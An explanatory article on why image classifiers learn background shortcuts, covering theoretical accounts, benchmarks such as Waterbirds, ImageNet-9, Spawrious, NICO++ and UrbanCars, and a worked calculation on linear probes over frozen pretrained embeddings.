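# Using pretrained image embeddings to reduce background shortcuts in image classifiers

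## Why image classifiers learn the background

An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "camel". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn their rules from labelled photographs. Sometimes the learned rule depends on the object's surroundings, such as the grass under a cow or the water behind a bird, and accuracy drops when those surroundings change. One proposed remedy is to take a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, leave it unchanged, and train only a small classifier on its output. Whether this helps depends on why the classifier learned to use the background.

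### The parts of a classifier, and a small example

These classifiers have two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder turns an image into a vector of numbers called an embedding. The head is the final linear layer. It scores each class by computing a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

A classifier's loss is a penalty that is large when the correct class gets a low score. Standard training adjusts the weights in small steps (gradient descent) to lower the average loss over all training images, an approach called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Each image counts equally in that average, so a rare kind of image has little effect on it.

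Suppose a developer has 1,000 training photographs, 500 of cows and 500 of camels. There are 475 cows on grass and 25 on sand, and these numbers are reversed for the camels. The animal's shape is a core feature, a property that defines the class. The ground is a spurious feature because it correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. A decision rule that relies on the ground is a shortcut. The correlation strength is the share of training images whose background matches their class, which is 95% here.

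Class and ground together divide the photographs into four groups. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority groups, where the ground points to the wrong class. The developer now tests a classifier on 1,000 new photographs in the same proportions:

| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 468 | 98.5% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 18 | 72% |
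| Cows on sand | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 961 | 96.1% |

Average accuracy looks excellent, but the classifier mislabels four out of five cows on sand. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is therefore 20%.

### The shortcut pays on average

A rule that uses only the ground gets 950 of the same 1,000 photographs right but fails on every minority photograph. A rule that uses only the animal's shape gets 7% of each group wrong because some animals are half hidden or badly lit, so it gets 930 right. The ground rule has the higher average accuracy, although its worst-group accuracy is zero.

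A rule that combines both features does even better, because the ground adds information where the shape is unclear. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off of this kind for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data.

This cannot be the whole explanation. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) points out that classifiers also rely on the background in tasks where the object's shape fully determines the label.

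### Simplicity bias

The background may be easier to learn than the object. Grass is a green texture, while the arrangement of a cow's legs, head and hide changes with every pose. Standard training tends to find simple rules even where complex ones would fit as well, a tendency called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A feature whose two classes can be separated with one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in five bands, which takes four cuts.

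They then built datasets in which a simple and a complex feature each predict the label. In the image version, every picture stacks a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection on a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. A network reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, but four standard network designs trained on the stacked pictures used only the digits. Shuffling the photographs at test time had no effect on the outputs, while shuffling the digits left the outputs unrelated to the label.

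Networks can learn a shortcut even when other features would give a lower average error. Shah and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on data in which a simple feature was right 95% of the time and several complex features were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature and made errors on about 5% of new examples.

These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the pattern holds widely. Their result may also overstate how completely the complex feature disappears. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task, using an analysis that ranks a network's components by importance, and finds networks that do respond to the photograph half.

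In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) show how learning an easy feature can hinder learning a hard one. In their model, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule that no linear boundary can express. A third input agrees with the label in most examples. Early in training, the weight on this third input grows exponentially, and the network soon classifies that majority of examples correctly by a wide margin. Their loss is then close to zero, so little remains to drive further learning, and the two-input rule stays weak. In the limit, accuracy is 100% on the majority and zero on the minority.

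The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share is fixed, the network eventually learns the true rule too, while keeping the shortcut.

How much easier must the background be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition for an idealised network. If α is the correlation strength, the spurious feature grows faster at the start of training exactly when

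spurious signal × (2α − 1) > core signal.

At 95%, the factor is 0.9, so the background needs a signal only about 1.1 times as strong as that of the animal's shape. At 75%, the background signal would need to be twice as strong. When the background signal is strong enough, the loss on the minority groups rises at first while the loss on the majority falls.

### Two failures in easy tasks

Nagarajan and colleagues designed tasks that rule out both explanations. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label perfectly, a linear boundary can separate the classes using that feature alone, and the spurious feature takes only two values and sometimes doesn't match the label. Linear classifiers still used the spurious feature, and relied on it more heavily as its correlation with the label grew. The researchers traced this to two properties of the training data.

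Nagarajan and colleagues call the first a geometric skew. When a linear rule can separate the training data, gradient descent run for long enough tends towards the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that fit every training point by a set margin. They observed that the more images a classifier must fit, the larger the weights it needs, probably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. Fitting all 1,000 animals by shape therefore takes much larger weights than fitting just the 50 exceptions. The solution with the smallest weights uses the ground for the other 950 and adds only enough shape information to correct the 50.

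Let r be the size of the weights that fit the minority examples by shape, divided by the size of the weights that fit all the examples by shape. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. When r is 1/16, the weight is at least 0.5, so switching the background is enough to erase a margin of 1. When r is 1, the minority is as hard to fit as the whole set, the upper limit is zero, and the shortcut disappears.

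The statistical skew arises because training is slow to undo its early reliance on the background. At the start of training all images have about the same loss, so the first steps increase the background weight in proportion to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps counteract this, but gradients shrink as the loss falls, so the background's contribution relative to the object's declines only like 1/ln t, where t is training time. At that rate, the relative contribution at step 1,000 doesn't halve until about step 1,000,000.

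To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took a dataset with groups of equal size and duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplication doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the duplicated set were still more vulnerable to a change in the spurious feature, on both digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Memorising the exceptions

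An overparameterised network, which has far more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, can reach zero training error with either rule by memorising the exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) argues that training favours the solution that requires less memorisation. In the invented example, the ground rule leaves 50 exceptions and the imperfect shape rule leaves 70, so training favours the ground rule. Memorising the training images of cows on sand then doesn't help the network recognise new cows on sand.

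The argument applies only when the majority group is large and the background is easier to read reliably than the object. In simulations, larger models no longer caused harm when the groups were made equal in size or the spurious feature was replaced with noise.

On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which blonde hair correlates with being female, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest network to more than 60% for the large ones. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds over land and water, it rose from 26.6% to at least 42.4%. These figures are for training that gave the minority groups extra weight. Under standard training, worst-group error was high at every model size. The experiments are therefore better evidence about why extra weight stops working in large models than about why standard training fails in small ones. The Waterbirds models were linear classifiers on randomly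 transformed embeddings from a frozen, pretrained encoder, so freezing an encoder does not by itself prevent the failure.

### Where the accounts disagree

Shah and colleagues' explanation requires the background to be simpler than the object, and Sagawa and colleagues' requires it to be less noisy. Nagarajan and colleagues' explanation requires only that the groups differ in size. Copying the minority photographs until the groups are equal should remove a statistical skew but not a geometric one, because repeating points doesn't change the max-margin classifier. This is also why Sagawa and colleagues found that giving minority examples extra weight was so ineffective in large models.

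Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains all failures, and this seems right. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) describes the problem using three factors: how strongly the background correlates with the class, how easily a model learns the background, and how easily it learns the object. On altered versions of Waterbirds, the difficulty due to the shortcut increased with the strength of the correlation and with noise on the bird, and decreased with noise on the background.

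More data can help, within limits. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to write down a rule plus the number needed to correct the rule's predictions across all the training images. Suppose the shape rule takes 5,000 more bits to write down than the ground rule but saves an average of 0.2 bits of correction per photograph. Above 25,000 photographs, the shape rule gives the shorter description.

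With still more data, a classifier can learn a third kind of rule, which uses complex cues to identify each picture's setting and fails in a new setting. Networks trained on coloured digits with small watermarks learned the three kinds of rule in the predicted order as the amount of data increased.

### Animals in new places, X-rays from new hospitals

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that a commercial image-recognition service labelled cows correctly on alpine pasture but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. The main experiment used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A classifier misclassified 19.06% of images from locations it had trained on and 41.04% of images from new locations, although the mix of species was similar.

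Cropping each picture to the animal cut the error rate to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank in absolute terms, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Lighting and leftover background inside the crop may account for some of the remaining gap. Using all the pictures from the same cameras instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only from 80.6% to 83.4%.

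In medical imaging, the "background" can be the hospital where the image was taken. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The network scored 0.931 on new images from the two sources together, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking patients from the two original sources by hospital alone gives 0.861.

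In a controlled version of the experiment, Zech and colleagues drew equal numbers of patients from the two sources and varied only how common pneumonia was in each. When 5% of patients at each source had pneumonia, AUC was 0.739 on the pooled sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other source, AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

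A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two sources, partly because it used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes the token as a feature the pneumonia network learned, but Zech and colleagues found its use only in the network that identifies hospitals. Their evidence that the pneumonia network used hospital cues comes from the AUC figures.

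Both teams started with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then fine-tuned them by continuing to train the encoder on the new task. This did not remove the problem.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists scanner manufacturers, surgical skin markings and chest drains among known medical shortcuts. In farming, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) cites a test on eight image datasets in which patches of mostly background were enough to beat chance in six. Unequal class sizes explained only part of that result.

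### When the background is legitimate evidence

Background is real evidence about what a picture contains. A naturalist who sees a blurred bird far out at sea, for example, will reasonably guess that it is a seabird. Calling this evidence spurious is a judgement about where and for what purpose someone will use the classifier. Bell and Wang surveyed machine-learning papers and found that "spurious" was used for four kinds of correlation: those that are irrelevant to the task, those that fail on new data, those that a human would not use, and those that do harm. These criteria can conflict. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature.

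For the cows and camels, the judgement depends partly on how often the animals stand on their usual ground, because the ground rule is right that often. The shape rule is right 93% of the time everywhere. The ground rule is therefore more accurate on a farm where 99% of photographs show animals on their usual ground, but less accurate if that share falls below 93%.

A feature that predicts the label reliably in many places can still be a shortcut. Zech and colleagues discuss pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. Drains are common in X-rays labelled with the condition, so a classifier that detects drains could do well at many hospitals. It would still miss the patients who need the diagnosis because they have not yet had a drain inserted.

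## Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background

Even when the background is useful evidence, a developer needs to know how much a classifier relies on it. Average accuracy can hide this reliance, so researchers sort the test images by background or alter them.

| Measurement | What it requires | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by group | A class label and a background label for each test image | Which combinations of object and background cause errors |
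| Same object, new background | A mask tracing each object, and a supply of backgrounds | How often the background changes the answer |
| Object alone | A mask tracing each object | Whether the object is enough for a correct answer |
| Background alone | A box around each object | How much the surroundings reveal about the class |

### Sorting and altering the test images

Sorting test images by background requires a background label for each image, such as "grass" or "sand". Someone must decide beforehand which property to label, and that choice limits what the results can show. For instance, sorting chest X-rays by the patient's age would not reveal that a classifier relies on metal tokens in the images.

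Once the photographs have both labels, the developer can compute accuracy for each group without further labeling, as in the table of cows and camels. The estimates are rough for rare groups. With only 25 cows on sand, each photograph changes the group's accuracy by four percentage points. A low score also doesn't prove that the sand caused the errors. For example, photographers may stand farther away from cows on a beach, which would make the animals smaller in the picture.

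Swapping backgrounds isolates the cause. It requires a segmentation mask, which marks exactly which pixels belong to the object. The procedure has three steps:

1. Cut out the object and paste it onto a background from another image of the same class.
2. Paste the same object onto a background from a different class.
3. Compare the classifier's answers to the two pictures.

Step 1 pastes the object onto a suitable background instead of using the original photograph because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which can themselves cause errors. Both pasted pictures have these flaws, so a difference in the classifier's results between them is probably due to the new background. Researchers report the result as a drop in accuracy or as a flip rate, the share of images for which the classifier's answer changes.

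The developer can use the same masks to show the classifier the object alone, usually on a black background. If it answers correctly, the object was enough to identify the class. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the classifier has probably never seen a plain black background in training.

Covering the object with a rectangular box is enough to isolate the background. Running the existing classifier on the covered images shows whether it responds to the background. Training a new classifier on them shows how much information about the class the backgrounds contain, whether or not the original classifier uses it.

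### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the most widely used benchmark for background shortcuts. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it by cutting birds out of photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), which includes species names and masks, and pasting each one onto a scene from the Places dataset. They labelled seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

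In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images in each group:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
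| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 5,794 |

Some later papers swap these numbers between landbirds and waterbirds. For example, the supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives 76.8% as the share of waterbirds, but that is the share of landbirds. Readers can't catch the mistake using the 95% rule, because 56 is 5% of one class and 184 is 5% of the other. They can catch it by checking the original paper, where Sagawa and colleagues identify the smallest group, with 56 images, as waterbirds on land.

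The test set has balanced backgrounds so that estimates for the rare groups are reliable. With the training proportions, it would contain only about 64 waterbirds on land. If a classifier got 60% of them right, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points. With the 642 such images in the balanced test set, it is 1.9 points.

Balancing creates a problem for average accuracy, however. Half of the test birds appear on the unusual background, compared with 5% in training, so a plain average would understate how well the classifier does on images like those it trained on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy of each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

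average accuracy = 0.730 × (landbirds on land) + 0.038 × (landbirds on water) + 0.012 × (waterbirds on land) + 0.220 × (waterbirds on water).

Suppose a classifier scores 99%, 80%, 60% and 97% on the four groups, in that order. Its weighted average is 97.4%, while the plain average over the test images is 87.1%. Readers can't compare results from papers that report different averages. As with the cows and camels, the weighted average can also hide a failure in the smallest group. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 60% to zero, the weighted average would drop by only 0.7 points.

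Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, although the network classified every training image correctly. Worst-group accuracy depended heavily on the training settings, falling to 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when training stopped after one pass through the data, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. A remedy can therefore look much better or worse depending on which version of standard training it is compared with.

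The validation set makes tuning easier than it would be in practice. It has 1,199 images, according to *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022). If a developer set aside that many images at random from data like the training set, about 14 would show waterbirds on land, and choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would depend on those few images. Sagawa and colleagues warn about this and explain that they balanced the validation set to make their comparison of training methods more stable.

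### ImageNet-9 and the Backgrounds Challenge

Researchers built the shortcut in Waterbirds deliberately, but Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, looked for shortcuts in ordinary photographs. They created a dataset called ImageNet-9 by merging ImageNet's detailed categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

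ImageNet provides boxes around many objects. The researchers used an algorithm called GrabCut to separate the objects from their backgrounds, and removed badly cut test images by hand. They made seven altered versions of the dataset. In Mixed-Same, each object appears on a background from its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. In Mixed-Next, it comes from the next class in a fixed order, so it is consistently wrong. Another version shows the object on black, and three show only the background.

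One of the background-only versions fills the gap where the object was with a repeated strip of the surrounding scene. The researchers did not use a neural network to fill the gap, because it might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

Their main measure is the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. A ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of images from the nine classes scored 89.9% on Mixed-Same and 75.6% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 14.3 points. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 82.3% and 76.3%, a gap of 6.0 points. The two networks did almost equally well on random backgrounds, and the second network's gap was smaller mainly because it did worse when the background matched. A smaller gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean better recognition of the object.

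Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the difference between the two networks. Training on finer categories reduced the gap by at most 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes had no noticeable effect.

Classifiers trained only on backgrounds reached about 40–50% accuracy on the original images, compared with 11% for guessing. However, some of the information in the background-only images may come from the object. A classifier trained only with objects on a black background scored about 23% on background-only images, apparently because the covered area reveals the object's size. Guessing is therefore too low a baseline for this test.

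For about 35% of the test images, the classifier was right on the original but wrong when the object was placed on a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the classifier needed the background for these images. The 35% figure may be somewhat too high because it also counts errors caused by rough cutting and pasting, which the background gap cancels out.

The other figure comes from backgrounds chosen to mislead the classifier. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made it predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, and trying more backgrounds can raise it but not lower it. No single background misled the classifier that often, but the most effective insect backgrounds made a ResNet-50 label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

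ImageNet classifiers with higher overall accuracy also did better on backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. A good score on backgrounds alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will fail when the background changes. Xiao and colleagues released their test sets along with a public competition, the Backgrounds Challenge.

Later researchers have used the background gap to compare pretrained encoders. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) measured it for SWAG, an encoder pretrained on 3.6 billion images. The gap was 10.4 points when the encoder was frozen and only a head was trained on ImageNet (a linear probe), and 4.4 points when the encoder was fine-tuned on ImageNet. A network of the same design trained on ImageNet alone had a gap of 5.4 points, so here the frozen encoder increased reliance on the background.

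A newer test set, *ImageNet-BG* (2025), contains 434,121 images, including unaltered ones. The altered images are graded by quality from "bad" to "very good", so a developer can check whether a result depends on poorly made ones.

### Spawrious

Generating pictures removes the need to cut and paste. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings: beach, desert, dirt, jungle, mountain and snow. Each text prompt specifies the breed and setting, so nobody has to label the pictures or draw masks. A captioning model filtered out pictures in which it did not find a dog.

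The benchmark has two designs, each with an easy, a medium and a hard version. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own usual background in the training data. In the hard version, for example, 97% of the bulldog images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other show a jungle. The remaining training images of every breed show a beach. In the test set, all the bulldogs appear on mountains, which were the usual background for dachshunds in training.

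The many-to-many design pairs two breeds with two backgrounds. In its hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on beaches and snow in training, while labradors and corgis appear only in mountains and deserts. Every training image follows this pattern, so the correlation strength is 100%. The test set swaps the two pairs of backgrounds.

A fine-tuned ResNet-50 with standard training scored 71.3% on the hard one-to-one test and 58.7% on the hard many-to-many test. The best of five alternative training methods reached 80.4% and 68.9%. All the methods scored 98–99% on new images that followed the training pattern.

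Checking which wrong answers a classifier gives helps to distinguish reliance on the background from general difficulty with an unfamiliar scene, and it requires no extra labels. When dachshunds appeared on snow in the hard one-to-one test, the classifier most often mistook them for labradors, the breed it had seen on snow in training.

Every breed has the same number of images. This removes a complication of Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Lynch and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty of Waterbirds.

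Their own comparison, however, may exaggerate the disadvantage of standard training on the hard versions, because they chose the easy, medium and hard versions according to how well standard training did on them. The ranking of methods also changed with the network. The method that did best on average with the smaller ResNet-18 was no better than standard training when both used ResNet-50. Bell and colleagues found that rankings also vary between benchmarks, which raises doubts about what some benchmarks measure.

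### NICO++

For *NICO++*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) collected real photographs instead. They searched the web for phrases such as "dog sitting on grass" and downloaded more than a million images. They kept an image only if two annotators both approved it, which left 232,400 photographs in 80 categories. All the categories share ten settings, including grass, water and dim light, and each category has ten more of its own.

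In the main test, a classifier is trained on six of the common settings and tested on the other four. A ResNet-50 with standard training averaged 77.6% accuracy on one choice of settings and 79.1% on another. When Zhang and colleagues instead trained the same network on other photographs from the test settings, it reached 85.5% and 86.3%. Its accuracy was therefore about 7 or 8 points lower in new settings.

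Another test gives each category different main settings in training. In one version, a setting that mostly appears with one category in training can appear with another in the test. A network with standard training scored 10.4 points lower on this version than a network trained on the test settings. The gap was 8.2 points in a version that leaves the main training settings out of the test. Misleading backgrounds probably explain part of the difference between the two gaps, but the versions also use different numbers of test settings.

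In real photographs, the background is hard to separate from other things that change with it. The "water" setting in NICO++ includes swimming, for example, and a swimming dog has a different posture from a dog sitting on grass. NICO++ therefore measures how well a classifier performs in new settings in general, and only a background swap can show how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the background. CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs in common and uncommon surroundings, applies a similar comparison to encoders pretrained on web images.

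### UrbanCars and the problem of several shortcuts

All these benchmarks treat the setting as the only spurious feature, but real photographs can contain several. Li and colleagues built UrbanCars to study two together. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as pickup trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a city or country scene, with a second object beside it. The urban objects include fire hydrants and stop signs, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

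The training set has 8,000 images, 4,000 per class. The background matches the car's class in 95% of them, and the second object independently matches it in 95%. Both cues match the class in 90.25% of the images, and neither does in 0.25%, or about 20 images. The test set is balanced across the eight combinations of two classes, two backgrounds and two kinds of object.

Li and colleagues also report three gaps, because worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the cases where both cues mislead. Each gap is the drop from average accuracy, weighted as in Waterbirds, to accuracy on images where only the background, only the object, or both are misleading. The table shows these gaps in percentage points for three training methods. Group DRO trains the network to reduce the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. Balanced retraining keeps the encoder and fits a new head on images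 in which all groups are equally common.

| Method | Cues with labels in training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Balanced retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Balanced retraining | Background only | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
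| Balanced retraining | Object only | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Under standard training, the drop in accuracy when both cues are wrong is far larger than the sum of the drops when each cue alone is wrong. One correct cue is often enough for the classifier to answer correctly, so testing the shortcuts one at a time underestimates how much they can reduce accuracy.

The table also shows that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another. When group DRO had labels only for the background, the loss from a wrong background shrank to 4.2 points, but the loss from a wrong object more than doubled. With labels only for the object, the reverse happened. A developer who measured only the background would have considered the first result a success. Balanced retraining had the same side effect to a smaller degree.

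Methods that infer the groups without labels had the same problem, because the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. One of these methods, EIIL, uses a partly trained network to guess the groups. With a network trained for one pass, EIIL cut the background gap to 4.2 points but raised the object gap to 24.7. With a network trained for two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8.

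This trade-off can be avoided. In newer experiments on UrbanCars, *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) found that EIIL left the object gap at 10.1 points, the same as standard training, and slightly reduced the background gap. Of the eight variants compared with standard training, only one had a clearly larger gap for either cue, and that result varied a lot between runs. The paper's own method, Peel, reduced the background gap from 8.3 to 0.5 points and the object gap from 10.1 to 2.1, and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%.

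*Peel, Don't Whack* also reports flip rates for exact swaps, which change one cue and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Under standard training, swapping the background changed 22.9% of the answers and swapping the object changed 18.0%. The background was therefore the stronger shortcut by flip rate, although the object was stronger by accuracy gap. The measures can disagree because a flip rate counts every changed answer, including changes from wrong to right, while a gap counts only the net loss of accuracy. With Peel, the flip rates fell to 1.0% for the background and 0.3% for the object.

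## What a stronger embedding changes and what it leaves unchanged

Freezing the encoder, as in a linear probe, keeps the biased photographs from changing the embeddings, but the developer still fits the head to those photographs. A simplified version of Waterbirds shows how this affects the errors.

### A worked calculation

Suppose the embedding holds just two useful pieces of information, a bird score and the background. The bird score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +d for waterbirds and −d for landbirds, so a larger d means a better encoder. The embedding records the background without error. Real embeddings are more complicated, so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism and don't predict the accuracy of any real encoder.

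The best head for data like the training set works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a waterbird divided by the probability of a landbird. It predicts "waterbird" when the log-odds are positive. Bayes' rule splits them into two terms:

log-odds of waterbird = 2d × (bird score) + log-odds of waterbird given the background alone.

The first term comes from dividing one bell curve by the other. For a bird score s, exp(−(s − d)²/2) divided by exp(−(s + d)²/2) is exp(2ds).

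The second term depends only on the training counts. The training set has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land backgrounds, so the term for land is −ln(3,498/56) = −4.13. It has 184 landbirds and 1,057 waterbirds on water backgrounds, so the term for water is −ln(184/1,057) = +1.75.

A waterbird on land therefore has a penalty of 4.13. The head mislabels it whenever its bird score is below 4.13/(2d), which happens with probability Φ(4.13/(2d) − d), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If all four groups were equally common in training, the background term would be zero and the error rate would be Φ(−d) in every group.

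| d | Error on waterbirds on land | Error on landbirds on water | Average error, training proportions | Error in every group with balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45% | 18% | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 17% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 2.5 | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.04% | 0.1% |

A better encoder helps because the bird score outweighs the background more often. For a typical waterbird, the score adds 2d² to the log-odds. That is 4.5 when d is 1.5, barely more than the 4.13 that a land background subtracts, and 18 when d is 3. The background still subtracts 4.13 when d is 3, so the head hasn't stopped using it. In every row of the table, the head makes about seven times as many errors on waterbirds on land as a head trained on balanced groups. As d grows, this ratio approaches the square root of 3,498/56, or 7.9, rather than one.

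Balancing the groups removes the penalty but lowers average accuracy if future photographs have the same group proportions as the training set. At d = 2, the error rate for waterbirds on land falls from 17% to 2.3%, while the average error rate rises from 0.7% to 2.3%.

*Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version of this result. One can maximise the average of the group accuracies by subtracting the logarithm of each group's share of the training set from the ideal scores from standard training. For a bird over land, this means subtracting ln(56/4,795) from the waterbird score and ln(3,498/4,795) from the landbird score, which cancels the 4.13 exactly.

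Some of the penalty arises because landbirds are more common overall, not because of backgrounds. Giving the two classes equal weight, without balancing the backgrounds within them, reduces the penalty to 2.94. The error on waterbirds on land at d = 2 is then 10%.

When the classes are the same size, the penalty for a correlation strength p is ln(p/(1 − p)). It is 2.94 at 95%, 4.60 at 99% and 6.91 at 99.9%. At 100%, every training image's background matches its class, so the penalty has no limit and no finite bird score can outweigh it. In practice, training stops at finite weights, so a classifier may still classify some birds on mismatched backgrounds correctly.

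The calculation also assumes that only the bird score improves. Suppose instead that the embedding records the wrong background for 10% of images. The background is then weaker evidence, so at d = 2 the error on waterbirds on land is 10% instead of 17%. If a new encoder raised d to 2.2 but also recorded every background correctly, this error would stay at about 10%. An encoder can therefore get better at recognising birds without improving worst-group accuracy. This may partly explain why the frozen SWAG encoder that Li and colleagues tested had a larger background gap than a network trained on ImageNet alone.

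*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) studies a similar model and relates worst-group error to the imbalance between groups and to the relative strength of the core and spurious features. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) studies another, in which the background reading is noisy too. The best linear rule for the majority then gives the background a positive weight, while the best rule for the minority gives it an equal negative weight, so no single linear head is best for both.

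### How real classifiers compare

There is some evidence that real networks add the two kinds of information in this way. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and recorded its scores for each full picture, for the bird on plain grey, and for the background alone. The bird and background scores added up to approximately the full-picture score.

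They also varied the correlation strength. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% after training with evenly split backgrounds, 73.8% at the usual 95% correlation, and still 38.4% at 100%. When the birds were shown on plain grey, the network trained at 95% reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%. It could evidently recognise most of the birds, and many of its errors on the full pictures came from its reliance on the background.

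A head fitted by standard training may rely on the background more than the calculation suggests. If a linear rule can separate the training embeddings perfectly, training tends towards the max-margin classifier, which keeps its weights as small as possible. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this classifier favours the directions in which the embeddings vary most.

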